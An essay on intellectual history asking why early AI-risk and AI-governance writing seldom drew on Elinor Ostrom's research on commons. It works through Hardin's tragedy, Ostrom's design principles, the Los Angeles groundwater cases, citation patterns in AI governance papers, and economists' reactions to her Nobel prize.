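# Why early writing on AI risk rarely used Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources

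## Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's findings

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist at Indiana University who studied how people manage shared resources such as pastures, forests, fisheries, irrigation canals and groundwater. Many scholars and officials of her time believed that these resources survive only under private ownership or government control. Ostrom collected cases in which the users had governed the resource themselves, sometimes for centuries. She won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work and titled her prize lecture *Beyond Markets and States*.

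Early writers on AI risk faced a problem that looks similar. The developers of a dangerous technology might all be safer if they all went slowly, but each has a reason to go fast. These writers described the problem using the "tragedy of the commons", the prisoner's dilemma, and race models, which show mathematically how developers trade safety for speed to finish first, but they seldom mentioned Ostrom.

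Two overlapping groups wrote most of these early texts. The rationalist community formed around three blogs: Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote from 2006; LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009; and Slate Star Codex, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander started in 2013. Rationalists wrote about reasoning, probability and game theory, and many of them thought that advanced AI might destroy humanity. The early AI governance researchers had closer ties to universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe later led research on AI governance there. The two groups read each other's work and shared much of their vocabulary.

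### Hardin's argument

The tragedy of the commons is named after an article that the American ecologist Garrett Hardin published in *Science* in 1968. Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture "open to all". A herder who adds an animal gets all the gain from it. The loss of the grass it eats comes later and is shared by everyone who uses the pasture, so the herder bears only a small part of it. Every herder therefore gains by adding another animal, and then another, so the herds keep growing even though the pasture is limited. Eventually the grass runs out and all the herders lose.

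A herder in this story may see the ruin coming and still do worse by holding back alone, because the neighbours' cattle will eat whatever grass he leaves.

Hardin meant the pasture as a metaphor for overpopulation, and he was not the first to use the idea behind it. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) traced that idea back through H. Scott Gordon's 1954 article on fisheries and an 1833 sketch by William Forster Lloyd to Aristotle, who remarked that people take least care of what belongs to the greatest number. But it was Hardin's version that spread. By the time Ostrom wrote, scholars had applied it to famine in the Sahel, acid rain, overspending by the US Congress and the organisation of the Mormon Church.

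Hardin saw two ways out of the tragedy, which in 1978 he called "a private enterprise system" and "socialism". Under the first, the pasture is divided, and each herder bears the full loss from overgrazing his own plot. Under the second, an authority decides how many animals may graze and punishes anyone who exceeds the number. Other writers presented one remedy or the other as the only solution. William Ophuls argued in 1973 for a government with major coercive powers, and Robert J. Smith argued in 1981 that private property was the only way to avoid the tragedy. Ostrom pointed out that they could not both be right. Both camps agreed that the solution had to come from outside, because they thought the users could not change their own situation.

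Scholars often restated Hardin's story as a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example in game theory, which is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both testify, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. Hardin's herders face the same choice, with overgrazing in place of testifying. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) made a related argument about groups in general, that a person who will enjoy a shared benefit anyway has little reason to help provide it. These are all collective-action problems, in which everyone would gain if everyone held back or contributed, but each person expects to gain by not doing so.

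Cooperation depends heavily on whether the players will meet again. In a one-shot game they meet only once, so nobody can reward or punish what the other did. In a repeated game they face the same choice many times, and each can decide whether to cooperate based on how the other behaved in earlier rounds. A player who cheats gains once but may be punished many times. Repetition makes cooperation possible among selfish players but does not guarantee it, and it helps much less when the players care little about the future. Ostrom noted that users who expect outsiders to strip the resource anyway discount the future so heavily that they are practically in a one-shot game.

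### What "open to all" leaves out

Ostrom's objection is easier to understand if we consider how hard it is to keep people from using a good and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

A loaf of bread is a private good because it is easy to guard and gone once eaten. National defence is what economists call a public good, because a country cannot easily leave one resident undefended, and defending one takes nothing from another. A theatre can turn people away at the door, but one spectator does not use up the play, so it is a toll good, also called a club good. Fisheries, aquifers and large forests are hard to fence off, and people do use them up. Ostrom and her husband Vincent, also a political scientist, called this fourth type common-pool resources.

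The label describes the resource, not who has rights over it. Two villages may graze identical meadows. In one, anybody can bring any number of cattle. In the other, only resident families may graze cattle, each up to a fixed number, and the neighbours keep count. The first meadow is under open access, meaning that no rules limit who may use it or how much. The second is a commons governed by its users. Hardin assumed his pasture was open access, so his argument applies only weakly to the second meadow.

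Ostrom thought that keeping outsiders away from a shared resource was not enough to protect it. Even a small, closed group of fishers can empty a fishery, so the members also need limits on what they take.

Ostrom also had practical doubts about both standard remedies, private ownership and government control. If rain falls on one side of a meadow this year and on the other side the next, splitting the meadow between two herders leaves one with more grass than needed and the other with a starving herd, when a shared meadow would have fed both. Fish and water move, so it is unclear what owning a particular part of them would mean. A government agency has to know how much grazing the land can bear and which herders are cheating. Ostrom used a simple game to show that an agency that punishes the wrong people often enough can leave the herders worse off than having no agency.

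### How Ostrom worked

Ostrom began by studying a single aquifer for her doctorate in the early 1960s. In the mid-1980s she realised that anthropologists, historians, engineers and others had already written case studies of a huge number of shared resources, mostly for readers in their own disciplines. Her colleagues' bibliography soon listed nearly 1,000 cases and later nearly 5,000. Her team chose a much smaller set of cases that were based on long fieldwork and recorded the resource, its users, their rules and the results, then coded these cases to compare them.

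Ostrom drew the book's cases from this kind of material and from her own fieldwork. Some of the institutions are very old, such as the rules for alpine meadows in the Swiss village of Törbel, for mountain commons in Japan and for irrigation around Valencia in Spain. She also devoted a chapter to failures and fragile cases, including two Turkish fisheries, a Sri Lankan fishery and several Californian groundwater basins. She needed these to tell which features of the surviving institutions mattered. The cases are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Ostrom acknowledged this, writing that the old institutions prove "the feasibility (but obviously not the likelihood)" of self-government.

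### The groundwater under Los Angeles

The origins of the Swiss and Spanish systems are lost, so Ostrom returned to the aquifers beneath Los Angeles for evidence of how people first escape a tragedy. These aquifers are deep beds of sand and gravel that rain refills slowly. If people pump out more water than the rain replaces, the beds can compact and lose capacity, and near the coast seawater seeps in and ruins them.

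California's law made matters worse. Owners of the land above an aquifer usually had a stronger claim to the water than the cities and water companies that pumped it for use elsewhere. But if a city or company openly took water for more than five years while there was none to spare, its claim became the stronger one. Nobody knew how much water there was to spare, or how much the others were pumping. Lawyers told their clients to pump what they needed and defend it in court later, so everyone raced to pump.

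The Raymond Basin, a small inland aquifer of 40 square miles, was the first where users stopped taking too much water. They had been overdrawing it since 1913. The city of Pasadena pumped as much as all the others together, and for some years it had put floodwater back into the ground at its own expense, which helped its neighbours as much as itself. In the 1930s it was no longer willing to do this and proposed that everyone cut back. The others refused, and in 1937 Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers.

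The court asked a state agency to measure the basin, which took until 1943 and cost about $53,000. The agency found that the producers were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year, over a third more than the 21,900 the basin could safely yield. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.)

Before the lawsuit, the race would have gone on if they failed to agree. Now a judge would decide who had to cut back, and nobody could predict how he would rule. In Ostrom's example, which uses rounded figures, the landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet, the cities and companies pump 18,000, and the total has to fall to about 22,000. A ruling entirely for the landowners would cut the cities and companies to 10,000, while a ruling entirely for the cities and companies would cut the landowners to 4,000. A proportional cut would leave the landowners with about 8,800 and the others with about 13,200, well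 above each side's worst case.

Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to share the cut in proportion, helped by the fact that a single lawyer represented 16 of them. One of the other two signed later. The last, the California-Michigan Land and Water Company, continued to fight the case and lost in the California Supreme Court. By then the judge had already made the agreement a binding judgment, in December 1944, and the parties could buy, sell and lease their shares.

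The state played a large part in this agreement. A court forced the users to address the problem, and a state agency supplied figures that everybody accepted. The same agency stayed on as "watermaster", the official who checked the pumping, with the state paying a third of the cost. The users worked out the deal themselves. Ostrom argued that they had used public institutions to bind themselves, and had reached a settlement faster and more cheaply than they would have through a full trial.

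Water users in the neighbouring West Basin then adopted the same formula. This was harder there because the basin had about 500 parties, no dominant producer, and inland cities that thought the salt water would never reach them. Still, by the 1960s the pumping race had ended in all the area's coastal basins.

Most of California did not do this. Ayres, Edwards and Libecap (2018) examined the state's 445 groundwater basins and found that 309 allowed unconstrained pumping and another 105 had only weak management plans. Users had defined rights to the water in the remaining 31, or about 7 per cent. The Raymond Basin shows that people who share an aquifer can escape the tragedy under favourable conditions, but they won't always do so.

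### The eight design principles

Ostrom looked for one set of rules that all the long-lived institutions shared and did not find it. Even Spanish irrigation systems that lay close together differed in how they allotted water. What they had in common was more general, and she set it out as eight "design principles":

1. Clearly defined boundaries settle who may use the resource and where it ends, so that outsiders cannot reap what members save.
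2. Rules that fit local conditions match what people may take to the place and season, and to the work or money they put in.
3. Collective-choice arrangements let most of the people who live under the rules take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring, by the users or by people who answer to them, shows whether others are keeping the rules.
5. Graduated sanctions start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the breach.
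6. Conflict-resolution mechanisms give people a quick, cheap way to settle what a rule means and who broke it.
7. Minimal recognition of the right to organise means that the government does not overturn the users' rules.
8. Nested enterprises handle small problems in small groups and larger ones in larger bodies built on top of them. This one applies only to resources that are part of a bigger system.

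Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and declined to say that any of the eight was strictly necessary.

A sceptic could question Ostrom's account of monitoring and sanctions, because watching your neighbours takes time and the benefit goes to everyone. Part of her answer was that good rules make watching easy. In Alanya, a Turkish port with about 100 fishers, the fishers draw lots for fishing sites each September and then move one site along every day. Whoever has the best site today will be there at dawn and will notice at once if somebody else is in it. Ostrom also argued that users want the information they get from watching. She thought most would keep the rules as long as most others did, and they have to watch to find out whether others do.

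This also explains the small fines. Someone who breaks a rule once in a bad year is still worth keeping in the system, and being caught shows him that the rules are enforced. During the 1930s depression, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka stole wood from the commons. The inspectors said nothing because they knew the thieves were desperate and expected the trouble to pass, and the commons survived. Tolerance was riskier in another village, Shiwa, during a drought. One broken dike could do enormous damage, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes every night until the drought ended.

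The eighth principle is closely related to a broader idea, polycentric governance. A system is polycentric when it has many overlapping centres of decision, none of which controls all the others. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the term in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where dozens of cities, districts and agencies provide public services side by side. They thought this arrangement might work as a system if these bodies competed, made contracts with each other and had somewhere to take their disputes, though reformers saw it as chaos. Water management in Los Angeles came to work this way, with cities, private companies, a voluntary association of producers, special water districts, state officials and the courts each responsible for part of it. Central government still has a role in a polycentric system, as one of several centres of decision.

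### Did she refute Hardin?

Ostrom expected roughly what Hardin expected when the users of a resource cannot talk, enforce promises or change the rules. She called the three models (Hardin's tragedy, the prisoner's dilemma and Olson's logic) "extremely useful" for explaining how rational people can produce results that none of them wants. She claimed less than people sometimes suggest when they say she proved Hardin wrong.

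Models hold some things fixed so that people can work out what follows. Ostrom thought it was dangerous to assume that the same things are fixed in a real fishery. The suspects in the prisoner's dilemma are in jail and have no say over the prosecutor's offer, but fishers and farmers often can change the terms on which they deal with each other. She wanted to know why some manage it and others don't. Dietz and Ostrom (2002) made the more general point in *The Drama of the Commons* that the logic of the tragedy seems inescapable but depends on assumptions about people's motives, the rules governing the commons and the nature of the resource.

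The Raymond Basin fits both accounts. For more than twenty years its users behaved like Hardin's herders, and they kept overpumping even after Pasadena asked them to stop. They reached an agreement only once they faced a lawsuit and had a measurement of the basin that they all believed.

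## What early AI risk texts cited

Two of the main texts on AI governance name neither Hardin nor Ostrom, so their references don't show that early writers on AI risk preferred Hardin.

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) laid out about fifty pages of research questions on how the world might manage very powerful AI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked a narrower question: how competing AI companies could avoid skimping on safety. They called this a collective-action problem, the kind of problem that Hardin, Olson and Ostrom had all written about.

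A third text, a research agenda that Jesse Clifton wrote for the non-profit Effective Altruism Foundation, does mention Hardin. Clifton wanted to know how powerful AI systems, or people using them, might do enormous damage by failing to cooperate.

The table compares the three texts and includes two game theorists alongside the commons authors. Thomas Schelling was an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. Robert Axelrod is a political scientist who ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma to see which strategies do well.

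| Text | Hardin | Olson | Schelling | Axelrod | Ostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| Askell and colleagues | not found | not found | cited | cited | not found |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | cited | not established | not established | not established | not established |

Dafoe and the OpenAI researchers left out the whole debate about the commons rather than siding with Hardin against Ostrom. They got their ideas about competition from other sources.

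However, two documents are too few to represent a whole field. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) were written for a wider readership, and Dafoe's citations aren't evidence of what those books cited, or of what Bostrom's article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cited. The claim that early AI risk writing seldom mentioned Ostrom is well supported for the two governance texts and plausible but unproven for the rest.

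### Races, deterrence and game theory

Dafoe described a technology race as a situation in which being ahead of others brings large gains. People in a race have a strong incentive to give up things they value, such as safety or transparency, for a better chance of winning. His main source for this was *Racing to the Precipice*, in which Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that take less care in order to finish first.

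Dafoe described that model's idea that a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead as plausible and important, but he asked whether the conclusion was robust. He pointed to an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. He also recommended the economic literature on auctions, patent races and market competition.

Dafoe drew mostly on international relations when he discussed ways to avoid a race. His examples included the failed American plans of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control and the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. He cited Joseph Nye on norms against cyberwarfare and Emanuel Adler on how experts helped bring about nuclear arms control.

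These are natural places to look if the competitors are states. Pasadena could sue its neighbours, but Dafoe noted that great powers lack a strong legal system for making binding commitments to each other. To a reader concerned with that problem, a missile treaty may seem more relevant than Ostrom's research on Swiss meadows.

Dafoe also described a danger much closer to Hardin's pasture. Even if humanity avoids war, tyranny and uncontrolled AI, he wrote, competition could slowly erode what people value. Each competitor would repeatedly have to choose between pursuing its real goals and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth. Rationalists call this a multipolar trap, a competition that forces every competitor to give up something they all value. Dafoe cited no literature on it. In his only note to the passage, he thanked a colleague, Daniel Dewey, for suggesting such a clear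 statement of the risks.

He gave well over a hundred notes and cited blog posts by Hanson and Alexander on other subjects, so neither a lack of references nor an unwillingness to cite informal ones explains the omission.

Askell and colleagues at OpenAI relied much more on game theory. They took their definition of a collective-action problem from the philosopher Jon Elster, who had based his on Schelling's. Under Elster's definition, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, and each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues changed the second condition, so that each person does better by not cooperating given what he expects the others to do.

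Suppose two companies can each be careful or cut corners. In this invented example, each gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its rival gets 12. This is a prisoner's dilemma. However much the companies trust each other, each does better by cutting corners, because it gets 12 instead of 10 if the other is careful and 4 instead of 0 if the other cuts corners.

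If the two companies will face the same choice many times and a company that takes advantage of its rival can expect retaliation, the value of cutting corners alone might fall from 12 to 8. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* can then expect 10*p* from being careful and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from cutting corners. Being careful is better if *p* is more than two-thirds, so the companies can cooperate if they trust each other enough. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

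Askell and colleagues used a general form of this calculation to identify five things that help cooperation. Companies are more likely to cooperate if:

- they are confident that the others will cooperate;
- they gain a lot when everyone cooperates;
- they lose little if they cooperate and the others don't;
- they gain little by taking advantage of others who cooperate;
- they lose a lot when nobody cooperates.

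Early AI risk texts cited Axelrod on the effects of retaliation and the value of some forgiveness, which can keep one mistake from starting a long cycle of distrust.

Askell and colleagues also cited research on shared resources, but only in a footnote and only for a point about games. They cited the economist Paul Seabright's 1993 article *Managing Local Commons* for the point that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Just before that article, in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Ostrom and Roy Gardner described farmers who ran their own irrigation systems.

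Of the three texts, only Clifton's agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation cites Hardin, and it makes little use of his work. Clifton wrote that researchers had applied simple games to collective-action problems such as pollution and the use of a common resource, and he cited Hardin's article as the source of the phrase "tragedy of the commons". He drew much more on research about war, including James Fearon's work on why rational states fight when a settlement would leave both better off.

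Clifton also thought simple games were inadequate for many real conflicts, in which each side knows things that the other doesn't, the sides can negotiate for a long time, and they can watch each other to some extent. These are some of the features that Ostrom thought were missing when people modelled a fishery as a prisoner's dilemma. Clifton used some research on institutions to think about contracts and commitments. For the benefits of being able to make a binding promise, he cited economic historians such as Douglass North and Avner Greif, who studied how institutions made trade possible.

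### Ostrom's questions without Ostrom

The two governance texts that don't name Ostrom still ask several of her questions. Dafoe suggested six conditions under which countries would be more likely to cooperate on AI:

1. They all see a strong interest in reaching an agreement.
2. They already trust each other.
3. They agree on what an agreement should look like, including what counts as keeping it.
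4. Others can check quickly, easily and publicly whether they are keeping it.
5. A country that keeps the agreement does not risk much if another breaks it.
6. The countries have little to gain by breaking it.

The pumpers in the Raymond Basin had the third and fourth of these conditions once the court had divided up the water and a state official was checking the wells. Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other areas of international cooperation on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first two, partly because he thought China and the West had a more cooperative relationship than the rivals in earlier arms races. He also thought new technology might make an agreement easier to check.

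Elsewhere Dafoe suggested studying how private companies in different countries had come to govern themselves, and why some of these efforts worked and others failed. Ostrom had asked the same questions about fishers and farmers. Dafoe thought the subject was particularly relevant because several AI companies had already introduced rules of their own. But he put the suggestion in a footnote and referred readers to a colleague's reading list.

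Dafoe, himself a political scientist, told AI researchers to learn from political science and recruit political scientists instead of "trying to reinvent good governance". He said that hardly anyone was yet applying such disciplines to AI. The research he had in mind was mostly about how to govern a state, including elections, courts, federalism and constitutional design. Ostrom's work is also political science, but he did not mention research on how the users of a resource govern themselves. The possible remedies he proposed included stronger international bodies, one of which would control dangerous AI development itself.

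Askell and colleagues came closer to the idea of self-government. They argued that AI companies would have their own reasons to solve the problem, since all of them would gain if none cut corners. They then looked at two American industries that had tried to regulate themselves.

The chemical industry ran a programme called Responsible Care. The nuclear power industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and helps their operators share good practice. Askell and colleagues reported that the institute is generally considered more successful. They suggested this may be because, unlike Responsible Care, it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the institute's programme and impose meaningful penalties.

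This comparison resembles Ostrom's account of the groundwater basins, where users wrote their own rules but relied on a court and a state agency to enforce them. But it is weak evidence, because the two industries differ in many ways besides their relations with a regulator, and two cases aren't enough to show which difference mattered. A paper about when competitors manage to restrain themselves could have used Ostrom's much larger set of cases, even if pumping water is quite different from building AI.

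The OpenAI paper also came close to Ostrom's ideas when it discussed monitoring. It argued that companies need some way to see whether others are keeping their word, but that complete openness would expose private data and dangerous systems. It recommended that companies open up gradually, with each step depending on what the others do. A company then risks less at any one step and has less to gain by cheating.

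"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) argues that a race to the bottom is not inevitable. It notes that drug companies also want to get products to market quickly, yet medicines are mostly safe enough for the public to accept, because regulation, lawsuits and customers have made carelessness expensive. The paper also acknowledges that sorting every company's behaviour into "cooperate" and "defect" is too simple, since companies can be careful to different degrees and may neglect safety without meaning to.

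Askell and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma and still concluded that companies could do a good deal to escape it. This makes it harder to argue that early texts rarely used Ostrom's research because people who used game theory thought cooperation was hopeless.

### What a missing citation can show

Two of the main texts by AI governance researchers never mention Hardin. This is good evidence against one version of the complaint, that these researchers got their understanding of competition from him.

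A missing citation is much weaker evidence about what people knew. Dafoe may have read Ostrom and decided that her cases were too different from his, or he may never have thought of her in connection with AI, and his notes would look the same either way. An author can also absorb an idea from conversation without knowing where it came from, which seems especially likely in a small community whose members commented on each other's drafts. Dafoe thanked both Bostrom and Yudkowsky for their help.

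A citation doesn't tell us much about influence either. Clifton named Hardin but based almost nothing on his work. If Askell and colleagues had cited Ostrom in the footnote where they cited Seabright, she would appear in the table, but their argument would be the same.

Some influence is indirect, and searching a text for surnames will miss it. In the sentence where Clifton cited Hardin, he also cited a 2017 paper by Julien Perolat and colleagues on how simulated agents use a shared resource. A reader who followed that reference would have met Ostrom's term "common-pool resource". Dafoe's reading lists may also have led readers to other work on self-government.

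Blog posts are even harder to compare with academic papers, because a blogger who explains an idea in his own words usually has no reference list and isn't expected to have one. A name missing from a post therefore means less than one missing from a paper with several pages of references.

### An exception on LessWrong

Rationalists had their own discussion of these problems. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander named the force behind multipolar traps after Moloch, an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children. He described many such traps, in which competitors sacrifice something they care about and end up no further ahead of each other than before.

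Some readers looked for academic work on the same problem. After a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute wrote on LessWrong that the institute might study the idea under a more respectable name, one commenter wondered why academics had no name for it. He thought the tragedy of the commons was related but did not fully capture it. Another suggested the economist Robert Frank's "positional arms race", in which competitors such as universities spend more and more to improve their rank, but their spending mostly cancels out. A third said that Alexander was partly describing externalities, costs that people impose on others without paying for them, and that economists had written a fair amount about these.

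Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about a similar kind of trap. A Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, can be bad for everyone and still last because no one can fix it alone. One of his examples is babies with short bowel syndrome, who were not getting the nutrition they needed from the standard American formula. Parents could not reform the medical system, but those who understood the problem might be able to get a better treatment from abroad.

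In 2018 Martin Sustrik, a software developer who wrote for LessWrong, published an essay on the site comparing Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* with Ostrom's *Governing the Commons*. He thought Yudkowsky had explained the problem very well but had offered no way to fix the system. He had found Ostrom's book while looking for evidence of how real people get out of bad equilibria.

Much of the essay summarizes Ostrom. Sustrik used her cases to attack what he called economic absolutism, the belief that either private property or state control is always the answer. One of his examples was the fishery at Mawelle in Sri Lanka, where fishers launch their nets from two sites about a mile apart on the same beach. Each site has different rules, which also change with the time of day. No economist's general model would have included the sea currents and other details that made these rules sensible.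 Sustrik compared such institutions to markets as the economist Friedrich Hayek understood them, because both use scattered local knowledge that no central planner could collect.

Sustrik was most interested in how people create these institutions. Alexander had made coordination failure sound almost supernatural, but Sustrik wrote that after reading Ostrom it looked no more exotic than hiring "a couple of lawyers and an accountant". He noted that the users of the Central Basin, another aquifer under Los Angeles, had set up their system for an estimated $450,000. This was less than the smaller, neighbouring West Basin had spent, because the Central Basin's users could learn from what their neighbours had done. Sustrik liked the idea of treating a new institution as infrastructure with a price, like a dam.

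Southern California had working courts and little corruption, so he also looked for a case in a worse place. On the left bank of the Gal Oya irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka, the farmers near the head of the canals were mostly Sinhalese and those further down were mostly Tamil. They didn't trust each other, and some talked of past murders over water. A project gave organisers, most of them college graduates from farming families, six weeks of training. Each then worked with the farmers along one canal and helped them make their own plans. Within a few months, Sinhalese and Tamil farmers were working together to clear channels that nobody had maintained for years.

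Sustrik wondered whether the small fines Ostrom described might backfire, as fines did in a study of day-care centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Parents came late more often after the centres began fining them, perhaps because they felt they were now paying for the extra time. But Sustrik accepted Ostrom's point that a small fine can build trust in the rules.

Sustrik's own conclusions were more speculative. Ostrom gave several reasons why officials in San Bernardino County failed to copy the West Basin's system, including the county's size. Sustrik guessed that the real cause was that people had imposed the system from above without enough discussion, and said he would like to see experiments on the question. He ended by suggesting that there might be a way out of every bad equilibrium, which Ostrom's cases don't support, since several of them were failures.

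The essay drew few comments at first, which surprised one reader who admired it. The site's curators later promoted it to the front page, although it was already old. The curator who explained the decision liked how Sustrik had applied abstract ideas from LessWrong to real institutions and connected them to outside research, but wanted to know how reliable Ostrom's book was and whether others on the site should read it. Someone replied that the book had little quantitative data and consisted mainly of examples followed by some cautious generalisations.

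When LessWrong later invited its users to review older posts, Sustrik wrote about his own. He still thought Alexander's essay and Yudkowsky's book were great introductions, but he said neither conveyed how complicated real problems are. He thought this left readers with naive game theory and eventually despair. In a real dispute, people play many connected games at once, and a change in one can open a way out of another. He offered no evidence about what readers had concluded, so his account is one well-informed member's impression of the community.

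Other users praised the essay too. One thought it added concrete detail to Yudkowsky's framework and asked for a review by someone who had also read Ostrom's book. Their interest suggests that some rationalists welcomed her work once somebody explained it. But Sustrik was writing about coordination in general, so his essay does not show that people working on AI risk had adopted her ideas.

One reviewer valued Sustrik's essay but questioned its contrast between rigid solutions and institutions that grow "organically", arguing that every institution grew somehow. The reviewer thought it would be more useful to ask how democratic an institution is, whether it covers the right area, and whether the people who run it suffer when it fails.

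The reviewer's other doubt was about size, because all of the examples were fairly small. Some farmers' irrigation associations in the Philippines, called *zanjeras*, compensate their officials with plots at the far end of the canal, where the water arrives last. If the officials share out the water badly, their own crops are among the first to suffer. The reviewer understood how this works for a canal, but asked what the equivalent would be for global warming or an arms race between many countries.

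## Neglect of Ostrom outside AI writing

If few people in any field had read Ostrom, her absence from early writing on AI risk may need no explanation specific to AI. Economists' reactions to her Nobel prize are the best-known evidence that she was not widely read.

### Economists and the 2009 prize

On 12 October 2009 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced that Ostrom would share the Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Williamson. Steven Levitt, the University of Chicago economist who co-wrote *Freakonomics*, responded the same day. Cafe Hayek's *Ostrom Does What Economists Should Do* (2009) quotes him doubting that more than one in five academic economists could have said the day before who Ostrom was or what she worked on. He couldn't have either, and after looking her up on Wikipedia he still had no memory of an economist ever mentioning her. Offsetting Behaviour's *More Ostrom*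 (2009) includes his next remark, that this reflected badly on him and showed how strong the boundaries between the social sciences remained.

Levitt's "one in five" was a guess, but other economists and journalists said similar things. According to *Elinor Ostrom and the Tragedy of the Commons* (Somin, 2009), Paul Krugman, who had won the prize the year before, admitted that he had not known Ostrom's work either. The Japanese economics blogger hicksian (2009), in *2009年度ノーベル経済学賞*, summarised Krugman's admission more mildly, saying that he did not know her work in detail. A business writer at Time owned one of Williamson's books but had never come across Ostrom. According to *Remembering Elinor Ostrom*, when the Princeton economist Avinash Dixit introduced her at a lunch in 2011, he said that some prominent colleagues "had never even heard of her".

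Some of the surprise had causes other than unfamiliarity with Ostrom's work. Nobody in an informal Harvard betting pool had picked her, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Elinor Ostrom and a Nobel Reality Check for the Economics Field*, but people can know a scholar's work well and still not expect her to win. The political scientist Henry Farrell knew her work and had seen a bookmaker offer odds of 50 to 1 on her. In *The Ostrom Nobel* (2009), he wrote that he was surprised she was in the running, because he expected economists to keep the prize for themselves. Levitt similarly predicted that economists would hate the choice because they wanted the prize to go to economists.

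Levitt also suspected that most young economists had barely heard of Williamson, who was an economist. This suggests that economists overlooked Ostrom partly because they had lost interest in research on institutions generally, and not only because she was a political scientist.

Krugman explained how this happened with a history he called a caricature. Economists who studied institutions were influential before the Second World War, but when the Depression came they could only say that its causes were complicated and had deep roots. Followers of John Maynard Keynes had simple mathematical models and a clear recommendation to spend more public money. The economists who liked equations won, and they kept their position even after Keynes went out of fashion. The economist Lynne Kiesling was harsher in Knowledge Problem's *Henderson, Smith on the Nobel and Its Implications for Economics*, blaming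 a "methodological hegemony" that left economists blind to work like Ostrom's. If she and Krugman were right, AI writers who learned about competition from economics may have picked up the same blind spot without making a decision about Ostrom.

Several eminent economists did praise her, however, including Schelling, whose work on strategy lay behind the OpenAI paper's definition of a collective-action problem. He wrote that Ostrom had "discovered" the study of the informal institutions people invent to ration a commons, and that she did great economics as well as great political science. His praise shows that a founder of the game theory cited in AI texts saw no conflict between that theory and her work, though he wrote it after the announcement, so it doesn't show how long he had been reading her.

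### How Hardin's phrase spread

Economists did not read Hardin very closely either. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, traced economists' use of his article over fifty years. Few engaged with it in the first decade, and those who did mostly thought he had found a good name for something economists already knew. In 1975 J. H. Dales borrowed Hardin's "apt phrase" to describe what happens to a resource when property rights are hard to assign. A 1982 article on fisheries mentioned Hardin only in passing.

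Later writers grouped Garrett Hardin with Ronald Coase and Harold Demsetz, two economists known for their work on property rights, and mostly stopped discussing his call for compulsory limits on births. One 1989 article credited him with documenting the overuse of resources, although he had given only a few examples.

Anyone can use Hardin's phrase "tragedy of the commons" after hearing it once, so his fame is poor evidence that people studied him and found him convincing. Ostrom's findings are harder to pass on in a phrase because they consist of many cases and a list of cautious principles.

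Elinor and Vincent Ostrom cited Hardin as early as 1971, and at first they described the tragedy much as economists did. But Elinor later recalled being "somewhat taken aback" when she first heard Hardin, because she thought their research had proved him wrong. Economists could find her side of the argument in well-known journals. Besides her 1993 article with Gardner, she published one on collective action and social norms in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2000.

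Teaching probably widened the gap. An economics teacher wrote in *Tragedy of the Commons* (Valuing Economics, 2009) that many colleagues used Hardin's village pasture to explain property rights. Brett Frischmann, who co-wrote the retrospective, wrote in *The Tragedy of the Commons, Revisited* (Scientific American) that large numbers of high-school students and undergraduates read Hardin's article every year. Neither gave figures, and the retrospective relies on quotations rather than citation counts. Still, a computer scientist or philosopher could plausibly remember Hardin from one introductory course and never have encountered Ostrom's work.

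### Where she was well known

Ostrom was better known in her own discipline, political science. She had been president of the American Political Science Association, and Levitt, who had never heard of her, found that she was "one of the most decorated political scientists around". Farrell expected political scientists to be "very, very happy" about the prize. Somin, a law professor, wrote that her work had been enormously influential in legal scholarship too.

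Somin may have overestimated the reach of Ostrom's influence, because he taught at George Mason University in Virginia, where she had many admirers. A writer who had learned from her work was gloomier in Education Next's *Nobel Prize Winner Elinor Ostrom and Her Theory of Co-Production*, calling her "the invisible woman" and her research little appreciated.

Political theorists, who ask what a just or legitimate government would be like, mostly ignored Ostrom. The Oxford handbook chapter *Elinor Ostrom, Governing the Commons* says that few of them had read her book or used its insights. It suggests that theorists tend to assume, without showing why, that the modern nation-state is the right unit to study. It also takes from Ostrom the lesson that theorists may not be able to design solutions to problems of justice, only recognise them once people have found them.

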